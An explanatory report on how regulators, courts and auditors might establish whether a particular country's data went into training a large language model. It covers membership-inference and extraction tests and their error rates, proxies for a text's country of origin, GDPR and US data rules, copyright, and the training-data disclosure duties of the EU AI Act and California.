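# Verifying which countries' data shaped a trained AI model

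## What would have to be proved, and with what access

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on very large collections of text. Much of it comes from the open web and includes newspapers, court judgments, forum posts and personal details from nearly every country. Some legal duties depend on where the material came from. A privacy law may protect people in one country, a copyright law may govern copying that took place there, and a contract may forbid a supplier to use data from a certain region. Anyone who wants to enforce such a duty, or show that they have met it, has to establish whether a given country's data shaped a given model.

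The difficulty starts with the way training works, because a finished model contains no list of what went into it.

### How training turns text into weights

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it outputs. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains, the weights start out random. The model receives a stretch of text and computes, at each point, how likely every possible next token is. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over many batches of text.

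One of the Copyright Office's examples is the sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes the model more likely to continue "there are few" with "people". Training on a different book that contains "There are few sights sadder" adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more likely. The final weights combine all these adjustments, and the training procedure does not record which text caused which part of the result.

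A single document is also a tiny part of any adjustment it contributes to. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each adjustment drew on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about two million tokens. The stage had 23,852 adjustments. A newspaper article of 1,000 tokens would supply about one two-thousandth of the tokens in a single adjustment.

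A trained model is also too small to store all of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates from experiments on small models that a model can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. The paper mentions a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At that rate, the model could hold about 29 billion bits, or about two bits for every thousand tokens of training text. A thousand-token article takes up roughly 30,000 bits as plain text. Two bits is an average, and a text that appears many times in the data can take up far more, which is why models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. A typical article, though, cannot be looked up in the weights. The developer may have kept the training data in separate files and may be willing to show them.

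### Four claims in one sentence

"This country's data shaped the model" can mean any of the following:

1. The data belong to the country. Some connecting factor, such as where a person is or where copying took place, ties them to its law.
2. The data were in the training set. This is called membership.
3. The data changed the model. Their influence is how much the model would differ if the developer had left them out.
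4. Someone can recover the data from the model. Memorisation is the retention of particular training text in the weights, and extraction means getting that text out, usually by prompting.

Suppose an Irish journalist writes a report on a planning dispute in Cork for an Irish newspaper, naming the residents who objected. The report is Irish data under almost any connecting factor. It may still be missing from the training set because a paywall blocked the web crawler or a quality filter removed the page.

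Even if the page was in the training data, its influence may be too small to measure. If forty other sites carried the same news agency text, for example, a model trained without the newspaper's copy would be practically the same.

Or perhaps the newspaper was the only outlet to cover the dispute, and the model has become slightly more likely to follow the name of the street with the name of the builder. The article has then affected the model, but there may not be a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) took the 1,000 texts that their test rated most likely to be in a small model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training set, far more than guessing would give, so training had left a detectable trace. Yet they could extract none of the 713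 with meaningful probability. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Successful extraction is better evidence that a text was in the training data than failed extraction is that it was absent, but it can still mislead. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, hold that extraction implies membership, while membership does not imply that extraction will succeed. But it can be hard to tell whether the text a model produces was extracted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact match from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed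 about 40% of the passages. Some had near-copies left in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and some were simple enough to guess, such as counting sequences. When a stricter filter also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

A model that reproduces three paragraphs of the Cork report may have learned them from a forum post that quoted them, even if the newspaper's own page was never in the training set. Whether the article was "in" the data depends on what counts as the same text, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes membership as "an inherently fuzzy concept". Before any testing starts, a regulator has to decide what counts as a match, such as only the complete page, any paragraph, or any run of fifty words, because the choice can change the answer.

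Knowledge of the story is even weaker evidence. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books. The model would still assign the text of the novels a higher probability with the name "Harry Potter" than with an invented name, because its training data would still include Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages. Banaei and colleagues measured a related effect when they added scientific papers to a training run. The model also gave higher probabilities to other papers from the same site that it had never trained on. That increase was almost twice as large as the additional increase from including a paper itself.

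### Who asks, and what they can see

In court, the question usually comes from a claimant. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that publishers who sue over training must prove that their work was used, while a developer who denies it must prove that it was not. They add that a company that wants to use someone else's model must first work out its legal exposure. A data protection authority, which enforces privacy law, asks more about people than about works, and may also need to know whether the model's weights count as personal data.

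What these parties can establish depends heavily on their access to the model, which comes at four levels.

**Text outputs alone**, which any chatbot customer can get by sending prompts, are enough to show memorisation if extraction works. They also allow some membership inference, a statistical test of whether a document was in the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that gives the model the opening of a document, collects many continuations and measures how closely they match the real text.

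With access to **token probabilities**, a checker can supply a text and see how likely the model rated each token in it. Shetty and colleagues call this grey-box access, and some commercial services offer it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on than to similar text they did not. But a predictable document gets high probabilities whether or not the model trained on it, so the stronger tests also use a reference model, a comparable model not trained on the document, to measure how predictable the document is in itself.

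A checker who has the model's weights can run the model privately, examine its internal workings and train it further, but the weights do not reveal the training set. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compare the usual forms of release and find that an outsider can check what the model trained on only if the release discloses the training data and procedure.

**The training records** are the data, the order in which the model received them and the logs of the run. Liu and colleagues note that it is straightforward to determine whether a text is in the dataset if you have the dataset and everyone has agreed when two texts are the same. Measuring influence in the strict sense also requires this level of access, because measuring it directly means retraining the model without the data in question. Outsiders seldom have such access. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe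 in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that developers may withhold training data because they fear copyright liability or losing a competitive advantage.

Courts and regulators can often order a company to hand over records. A buyer gets the access its contract provides. The developer has access to everything, but it has a stake in the answer, so the others need more than its word. Even full access to the model won't establish the connecting factor. For example, the checker has to find out where the people in the Cork article live from sources in Ireland or from information that came with the text.

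### How often a test is wrong

Without the training records, a checker gets a score for each document and has to pick a threshold above which the test reports that the document was used in training. The false-positive rate is the share of unused documents that the test reports as used, and the true-positive rate is the share of used documents that it reports as used. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

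The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen used document above a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers all thresholds, including those that produce too many false accusations to be useful to a court.

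A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the data were not in the training set. A p-value of 0.01 means that unused data would produce such a result one time in a hundred, not that there is a 99% chance that the developer used the data.

That last confusion is easy to fall into, and it can be costly. In the OLMo experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one test had an AUC of 0.767, which sounds respectable, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 3.8% of the used documents. Suppose an authority runs this test on 10,000 Irish articles, of which the developer used 1,000:

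| | Test reports "used" | Test does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |
| Not used | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| All articles | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Only 38 of the 128 positive reports are right, or about 30%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but there are so many unused articles that 1% of them is more than the number of used articles the test detects. According to Banaei and colleagues, 79% of positive reports are right when half of the candidates were used, 17% when one in twenty was used, and 0.8% when one in five hundred was used. An authority will rarely know which case applies, because the share of Irish articles that the developer used is close to what it is trying to find out.

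The 1% false-positive rate may be unknown too. Zhang and colleagues argue that measuring it properly requires training versions of the model without the document and seeing how often the test still flags it. Nobody outside the company can do that for a large commercial model. Trying the test on articles published after the model's training ended is a poor substitute, because newer articles cover different events and the test may be detecting the difference in date.

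### Why proving absence is a different task

One well-documented article is enough to show that a developer used Irish data, and the accuser can choose one that is easier to detect because its text appears all over the web. The claim "No EU data went into training" covers every document in the training set, so a single counterexample disproves it.

A negative test result does little to support such a claim. In the table above, the test does not flag 9,872 articles, and 90.3% of those were indeed unused. But 90% of all the articles were unused, so the authority learns almost nothing from the negative result. Pooling documents does not remove the problem. Shetty and colleagues included five datasets in a model's training data, then applied an existing test for whole collections. At the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, the test missed three of the five.

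They therefore built a test for positive evidence of non-use. It starts with a reference model known not to have trained on the dataset, for instance because its training ended before the dataset came out. They train a copy of this model on the dataset while also teaching it to imitate the suspect model. They then rank the documents by difficulty for each of the three models. If the suspect model's ranking agrees more closely with the original reference model's than with the copy's, that is evidence that the suspect model did not train on the dataset. In trials on eight datasets with a small model, the test never indicated non-use for a dataset the model had trained on. When given portions held back from training, it correctly indicated non-use for seven of the eight and was inconclusive for the other.

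This is a real advance for someone asking about one publisher's archive. It helps much less with a country, because the checker must have the whole dataset and nobody has a complete copy of "EU data". The test also assumes that the developer used either all of a dataset or none of it, so it can't handle a case where the developer took half of a newspaper's archive.

The other route is to record the evidence during training. Liu and Sharma propose a certificate that stores a fingerprint of the data and of the weights at every training step, with random replays of about 1% of the steps to catch a trainer who cheats. A verifier who also has the training data can check that a particular text was left out. They tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and in their main large-model tests it added at most 19% to training time. It cannot help with a model that was already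 trained without a certificate. A verifier can also use the certificate only to check specific texts, so a developer who wants to certify that no EU data went in must first sort the entire training set by country, and the certificate will be only as reliable as that sorting.

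## Deciding which country a piece of data belongs to

The planning report from Cork was easy to call Irish because its author, its publisher and the people it named were all in Ireland. Many web pages have an author in one country, a publisher in a second and a server in a third. Which law applies may depend on another fact, such as where the AI developer has an office. Before anyone can check whether a country's data went into a model, they have to choose a connecting factor, the fact that ties data to a country, and laws differ on which one to use.

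### Privacy law in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Whether it applies depends largely on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

Under Article 3(1), if an organisation has an establishment in the EU, such as a branch office, the GDPR applies to any processing connected with what that establishment does, even if the processing happens elsewhere. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), a single employee who works in the EU on a stable basis can be enough for the GDPR to apply, if the processing is connected with that employee's activities there. The nationality and location of the people in the data make no difference. The Board gives the example of a French company whose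 car-sharing app is available only in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The GDPR still applies to its customers' data.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to organisations with no EU establishment when they process the data of people who are in the EU, and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there. Citizenship and residence are again irrelevant. The person must be in the EU at the moment of the offer or the monitoring, and the organisation must be targeting people there. The European Data Protection Board considers an Australian news service outside the GDPR if it sells only to customers in Australia, even when one of them keeps using it on holiday in Germany. A US start-up that offers a city-map app to tourists in Paris and Rome is covered.

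To work out whether the GDPR covers a piece of training data, an auditor has to look at the developer's business before the data itself, because the regulation does not divide documents into European and foreign ones. If a company in Paris trains a model on a web crawl, the GDPR covers all the personal data in the crawl, including a Peruvian's blog about her garden in Lima. If a company in Texas with no EU business trains on the same crawl, the GDPR may cover none of it, including posts by people in Paris. It also makes little difference who did the crawling. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, cover both developers who scrape for themselves and those who reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped.

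### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

Nationality matters under the US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202. The rule restricts deals that would give six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about "U.S. persons". The official text in the Federal Register, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), defines that term to include US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world and anyone in the United States, so it covers both an American living in Shanghai and a Chinese citizen studying in Boston.

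The rule covers government-related data in any amount, but it covers health, financial, biometric, genetic and precise location data, and certain combinations of identifiers, only in bulk. The Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* sets the bulk threshold at more than 100 people for genomic data, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for identifiers such as a name linked to a Social Security number. The rule applies even to anonymised data. It exempts data already lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, which probably includes most of an ordinary web crawl. The rule matters more for a model trained on hospital records or on data from a phone app.

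Two of the rule's examples involve AI. In one, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about U.S. persons, and the chatbot can reproduce their health data when prompted. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The rule prohibits this because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could use the chatbot to access the training data. In the other example, a US gambling company trains an algorithm on bulk personal identifiers to find impulsive users for targeted advertising. Another company's subsidiary knows that the algorithm can reveal the identifiers and licenses it so it can pass those identifiers to its parent in a country of concern. The rule prohibits this as evasion.

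The examples are only for information and do not change the text of the rule. But in both, the offence is giving someone access to the data through the model, and training on the data is not enough by itself. The government would have to show whose data the model was trained on and that someone could extract them.

### Copyright and the place of copying

Copyright law usually ties a case to the country where the copying took place. In training, a crawler saves the page, the developer downloads the collection, and the training software loads it onto the machines that train the model. Each of these steps makes a copy, and they can happen in three different countries. By default, each country's copyright law restricts only what happens on its own territory, so the author's nationality and the website's address do not determine which law governs a copy.

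Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, argues that this leaves a loophole because countries have different exceptions for copying in AI training. Servers and staff can move almost anywhere, so a developer can train where the copying is lawful and then offer the model everywhere else. When the model reaches a country with a stricter law, the copying has already happened abroad. Stability AI used this defence when Getty Images sued it in the English High Court. As of 2024, Rättzén had not seen developers relocate for this reason, although OpenAI had told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could drive innovation abroad.

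One response is to make market access depend on how the developer trained the model, as the EU has begun to do. This closes the loophole for the EU, but other countries may follow, as Brazil has indicated it will. Rättzén warns that developers would then face conflicting laws for the same act of copying. Each country would also be regulating conduct on another's territory. He suggests borrowing from patent law, where treaties settled how far a country may act against imported goods made abroad by a patented process. A similar copyright treaty could cover imported models, if countries agreed on one. Another option is to regulate what the model produces instead of how it is trained.

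The loophole argument also assumes that no copy crosses the border with the model. If the weights contain memorised text, that may be false for some works, and a court could find that each download of the model creates a new copy in the country where it takes place.

The choice between these approaches determines what evidence an auditor needs. If data belongs to the country where it was copied, the auditor needs records of where the servers were, which only the developer and its suppliers have. Under a market-access rule, the auditor needs to know where the developer sells the model, which is usually public.

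### What an auditor can tell from the data

A web page rarely records its author's location or nationality. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that there are no data on the geographic origin of the texts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. Even auditors with access to the training data have to use proxies to infer a text's country.

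The easiest clue to use is the country code at the end of a web address, such as .ie for Ireland. When a site has one, it is a good guide to the site's audience. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2025), in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, checked 200 popular sites with the codes of eight countries and found that 191 of them, or 96%, mainly served the country in their code. But most sites have no country code. In the sample behind *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024), over 45% of documents were on .com, which anyone in the world can use. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, could label only 10.38% of 10.3 million websites with English text by country code.

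According to *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020), country-code domains over-represent countries like Estonia, which use theirs extensively, and under-represent the United States, where few sites use .us. Some codes are useless for identifying a country, such as .ai, which belongs to Anguilla but is used by AI companies around the world.

Language models can fill some of the gaps. Bozzolan and colleagues gave five open models the addresses of sites with generic endings such as .com, and the models named the right country 39% to 53% of the time. When the models could also visit the sites, the best two reached about 90%. But most of the test sites came from countries whose main language is little used elsewhere, such as Italy, Korea and Turkey. Sites in languages shared by many countries, such as English, Spanish or French, are likely to be harder. A site may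 also have changed between the crawl and the model's visit.

Server location, by contrast, gives an answer for nearly every page, but the answer is often misleading. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages from C4, a cleaned English crawl from 2019. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many as the United States, or about 27 pages, although tens of millions of Nigerians speak English. Server location undercounts their writing because many websites rent space in foreign data centres. Some websites also keep copies around the world so that each visitor gets a nearby one, so the result can depend on where the auditor is.

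The figures are also easy to misread. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, which was about 1.7% of the sample. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* mistakenly gives 3.4% as India's share of the whole collection.

Language narrows down the country of origin less than one might expect. English made up 42.08% of a Common Crawl release from late 2025, and English text can come from any country. Spanish is not much better as evidence that data came from Spain. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) found that, among Spanish image captions that mentioned a location, 26.4% of the locations were in South America and 40.9% were in Europe as a whole.

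*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued datasets from research papers on language technology. The first automated pass often inferred a dataset's country from its language, the researchers' institution or a passing mention. Human auditors checked 400 of the records and judged 187 of the country attributions wrong. After the team tightened the rules, only 18.2% of 13,462 records had explicit evidence of a country.

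A dataset publisher's country is often easy to find, but the data may come from or describe a different country. Nwatu and colleagues identified the countries of dataset producers with 96.9% precision. Yet for 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, foreign institutions had produced most of the datasets about that country. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) reports that datasets assembled by North American and European creators hold 93% of text tokens, but the people who wrote the text may have lived elsewhere.

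Lucy and colleagues looked for place names on websites' "about" pages and could tag 63.2% of sites with at least one country. In a sample they checked by hand, the country named most often was the site's real home in 79.46% of tagged cases. This method does not help with a social network, where the publisher's address is the same for every user.

Account records are more direct evidence of a user's country. A platform may hold the country a user chose at sign-up, a phone number and the network address of each login. These can conflict. For example, an Australian on holiday in Germany has an Australian phone number and a German network address. A web crawl does not include these records, so the auditor would need the platform's cooperation or a legal order to get them.

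The last proxy is the places named in the text, which software has become good at recognising. In a test by Basu and colleagues with about 57,000 place names, simple matching against a list was right in only 24% of the cases where it assigned a country, partly because some names, like Cambridge, exist in several countries and others, like Buffalo, are also ordinary words. A language model with access to a place-name database was right 97% of the time and found 91% of the locations. But between 55% and 58% of the English captions in three large collections had no usable location. The rate depends on the subject. In one collection, 19.8% of captions about flags lacked a location, compared with 83.0% of captions about kitchens. Even a correctly identified place only shows what the text is about, and *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the photograph or the contributor may have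 come from somewhere else.

Combining proxies reduces the errors. Bozzolan and colleagues labelled sites using lists of popular sites in each country. They checked each listing against the site's country code or, if it had none, against the language of the page and the continent of the server. In a sample of 200 labels, 97% were right. But they left out sites where the signals disagreed. An auditor checking a claim of "no EU data" cannot do that, because the claim covers those sites too.

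### A Nigerian student in Dublin

Suppose a Nigerian student living in Dublin writes a post in English on a US platform. She uses her real name, describes how she managed her asthma at school in Lagos and later in Ibadan, and asks whether anyone knows a good clinic in Dublin. A public web crawl copies the page onto a server in Virginia. A Californian developer with no office in the EU downloads the crawl to Singapore, trains a chatbot there and sells it in many countries, including Ireland.

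| Factor or proxy | Country | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 3(1) | None | The developer has no EU establishment |
| GDPR, Article 3(2) | Arguably the EU | She is in Dublin, and the developer sells its chatbot there |
| Copyright | US and Singapore | The copying took place there |
| US bulk-data rule | Not US data | She is not a U.S. person, and the page is public |
| Country-code domain | None | The platform uses .com |
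| Server location | US or Ireland | The platform may keep a copy near Dublin |
| Language | None | English |
| Publisher's address | US | The platform's head office |
| Account records | Nigeria or Ireland | Nigerian phone number, Irish logins |
| Places named | Nigeria | Two Nigerian cities, one Irish |

Whether the GDPR applies depends on facts unrelated to the post. A regulator could argue that the developer used the post to build a service it offers to people in Ireland, including her. If the developer sold nothing in the EU and monitored nobody there, Article 3(2) would not apply, even though she would still be in Dublin. It also might not apply if she had moved back to Lagos before the developer launched the chatbot. But if the developer were in Paris, Article 3(1) would cover the post wherever she lived.

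If she spent a year at a university in Boston, she would be a U.S. person under the US rule during that year, but the exception for public data would still apply. Copyright depends on the laws of two countries she may never have visited.

None of these legal tests leads to Nigeria, though Nigeria's own privacy law might. Many people would name Nigeria first, as would software that counts place names. The best evidence that she was in Dublin is the login record, which is not in the crawl. If the developer removed every page with an EU country code or an EU publisher and advertised a model with "no EU data", her post would still be in the training set.

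### Translation, deduplication and rewriting

Developers usually process text before training on it, and this can remove the clues that the proxies depend on.

Translation changes a text's language and often the website it appears on. The largest source of text in C4 was Google's patent site, which publishes machine translations of foreign patents. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the share of translations, because many of those offices also accept an English version. A Japanese inventor's patent can therefore enter C4 as English text from a US company's .com site, and every proxy except perhaps the places named in the text would miss the connection to Japan.

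Deduplication removes repeated text, usually leaving one copy. If forty sites carry the same news agency report about Cork, the surviving copy may come from a British newspaper. The Irish text is still in the training set, but a count by country code will record it as British.

Filters can also remove a region's pages before an auditor sees the data. Lucy and colleagues found that software meant to select English pages can discard English text from countries where English is not the main language, partly because the software assumes that a page contains only one language. An auditor who sees only the final training set will undercount those countries. They may also miss a legal breach, because the European Data Protection Board treats collecting and storing personal data as processing, and the developer has done both even if it later discards the page.

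Rewriting text with a language model can remove even more clues. A model might turn the student's post into a question and answer about asthma, with no name, cities or web address. The text may still have legal ties to a country after those clues are gone. Rewriting the post required copying it, so the copyright law of the country where the software ran still applies. If someone can still identify her from the new version, it is still personal data. But an auditor who has only the new version cannot tell that she wrote the original or where she was.

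The developer can avoid this by recording the origin when it collects a page and keeping that record with the page through every later step. Many datasets lack even simpler information. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* describes an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, over 70% of which had no licence information.

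## What training records show, and how to tie them to the weights

A developer that keeps a record of where each page came from can answer many questions about a country's data by searching its own files. Outsiders see much less. The EU and California make developers publish a short account of their training data, regulators can demand more, and a court can order a developer to open its files. These documents describe the data but don't show that it produced a particular set of weights. Showing that takes separate technical methods, which researchers have mostly tried on small models.

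### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even for free, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers every stage of training but not documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question.

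| Part of the form | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, EU release date and any existing model it modifies |
| Overall data | Size band for each medium, types of content, languages, latest collection date |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and in which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
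| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, a description of the content, the largest domains |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and from which products |
| Synthetic data | The AI models whose outputs the provider trained on |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |

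The form covers geography in two places. In the section on overall data, the provider describes "national/regional or demographic specificities" only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. In the section on scraped websites, the description should include geographical characteristics, but the form doesn't specify how much detail to give, so a provider might write "websites from around the world". A separate field covers languages, with a focus on the EU's official ones, though language is weak evidence of where data came from.

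The list of domains is more useful because an auditor can count the country codes in it. Providers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A regional newspaper in Cork could easily rank too low to be listed. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted domain.

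A larger gap is that the list covers only what the provider scraped or had someone else scrape. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who got the Cork article from there only has to name Common Crawl, not the websites in it.

Smaller public datasets can go unnamed too. A dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the developer used in that medium. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, or 300 million articles of 1,000 tokens each. An archive of the entire Irish press would probably fall below that threshold.

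The form requires very little information about licensed data, on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contract and already know their work was used. This works for copyright, but the data may also name people who weren't party to the contract. If an Irish publisher licenses its archive, for example, residents named in a planning report in it can't learn from the summary that their names were used in training.

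The form also leaves out the proportion of data from each source, to protect trade secrets. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in the same band can differ by a factor of 10,000 in the amount of text they were trained on. Even a complete and accurate summary therefore won't show what share of the data came from Ireland.

Models released before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until 2 August 2027. Their providers may then leave gaps if they explain that the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and links to the original model's summary, if there is one.

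### What developers have published

At first the largest developers ignored the form. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the digital policy think tank Open Future, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty took effect and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with only brief descriptions of the data. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

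They graded these documents on up to 242 points. The document for Apertus, a model from a Swiss public research initiative, scored highest, and the one for Phi-4 scored lowest. Where the form asks about public data, the Phi-4 document had a statement that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, showed that a provider can disclose regional details. It described Polish and EU legal and administrative material, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. But Bielik is a modified version of a Mistral model, so these details cover only the data its developers added.

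The big developers may have stayed silent because nobody could yet punish them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suspected in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that companies were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. The later rise in the number of summaries fits this explanation. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including ones from all six of those developers. It also listed 46 models that the lab believes need a summary and don't appear to have one.

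Most of the new summaries give little detail. The lab grades each one for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. Models from Pleias, a small French company, got A+ for both. The lab's method treats optional fields as compulsory, so a summary can get a poor grade without breaching the law. The graders mostly have only the document to go on, so a good grade doesn't prove that the summary is honest.

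For an auditor interested in one country, the specific omissions matter more than the grades. In August the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly calls for them. Most providers said they used datasets such as Common Crawl, but not which version. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every month or so, and anyone can look up whether a given page is in it. If a developer named the version, the Cork newspaper could check whether its article was in the crawl, but not whether the developer had filtered it out.

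Some of the wording commits the provider to nothing. The lab cites Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. A regulator can't hold Microsoft to that, since it would be true whether or not Microsoft used the method.

### California's version

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. They must describe the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds and approximate number of data points, and when they collected the data. They must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they bought or licensed any of it.

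In some respects the law goes further than the EU's. It covers systems released or substantially changed since January 2022, and it explicitly requires disclosure about personal information. But it provides no official form and doesn't require developers to list domains, languages or countries. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions without details about specific datasets. A reader could learn from them that a developer used public web pages, but very little about where those pages came from.

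### What the AI Office can demand

Providers must also keep more detailed documentation that the public does not see. Annex XI of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires it to cover the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained and selected them. The annex does not explicitly mention countries, although "provenance" could be read to include them.

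Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, it can demand documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API (a connection that lets software send prompts to the model) or other technical means, including source code. In serious cases, the office can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers can be fined for giving inaccurate answers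 as well as for refusing access.

The office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that these developers had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores the request can expect another one, and a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission has not named the companies. A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which also reports that the requests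 may lead to formal investigations.

These powers are of limited use for tracing a country's data. The office can use them only to assess compliance with the AI Act, which does not require developers to sort data by country. When it supervises the public summaries, it checks whether the provider filled in the form properly, not whether particular works were in the training data. A provider might also dispute whether "additional information" includes the raw training data. A national data protection authority may be in a better position, since Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand access to all the personal data and information it needs for its work.

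### Records in court

Courts have examined training records in more depth than regulators have, at least in public. The best-known example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three American authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled on how Anthropic had acquired and used the books. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, so it required no statistical test of the model.

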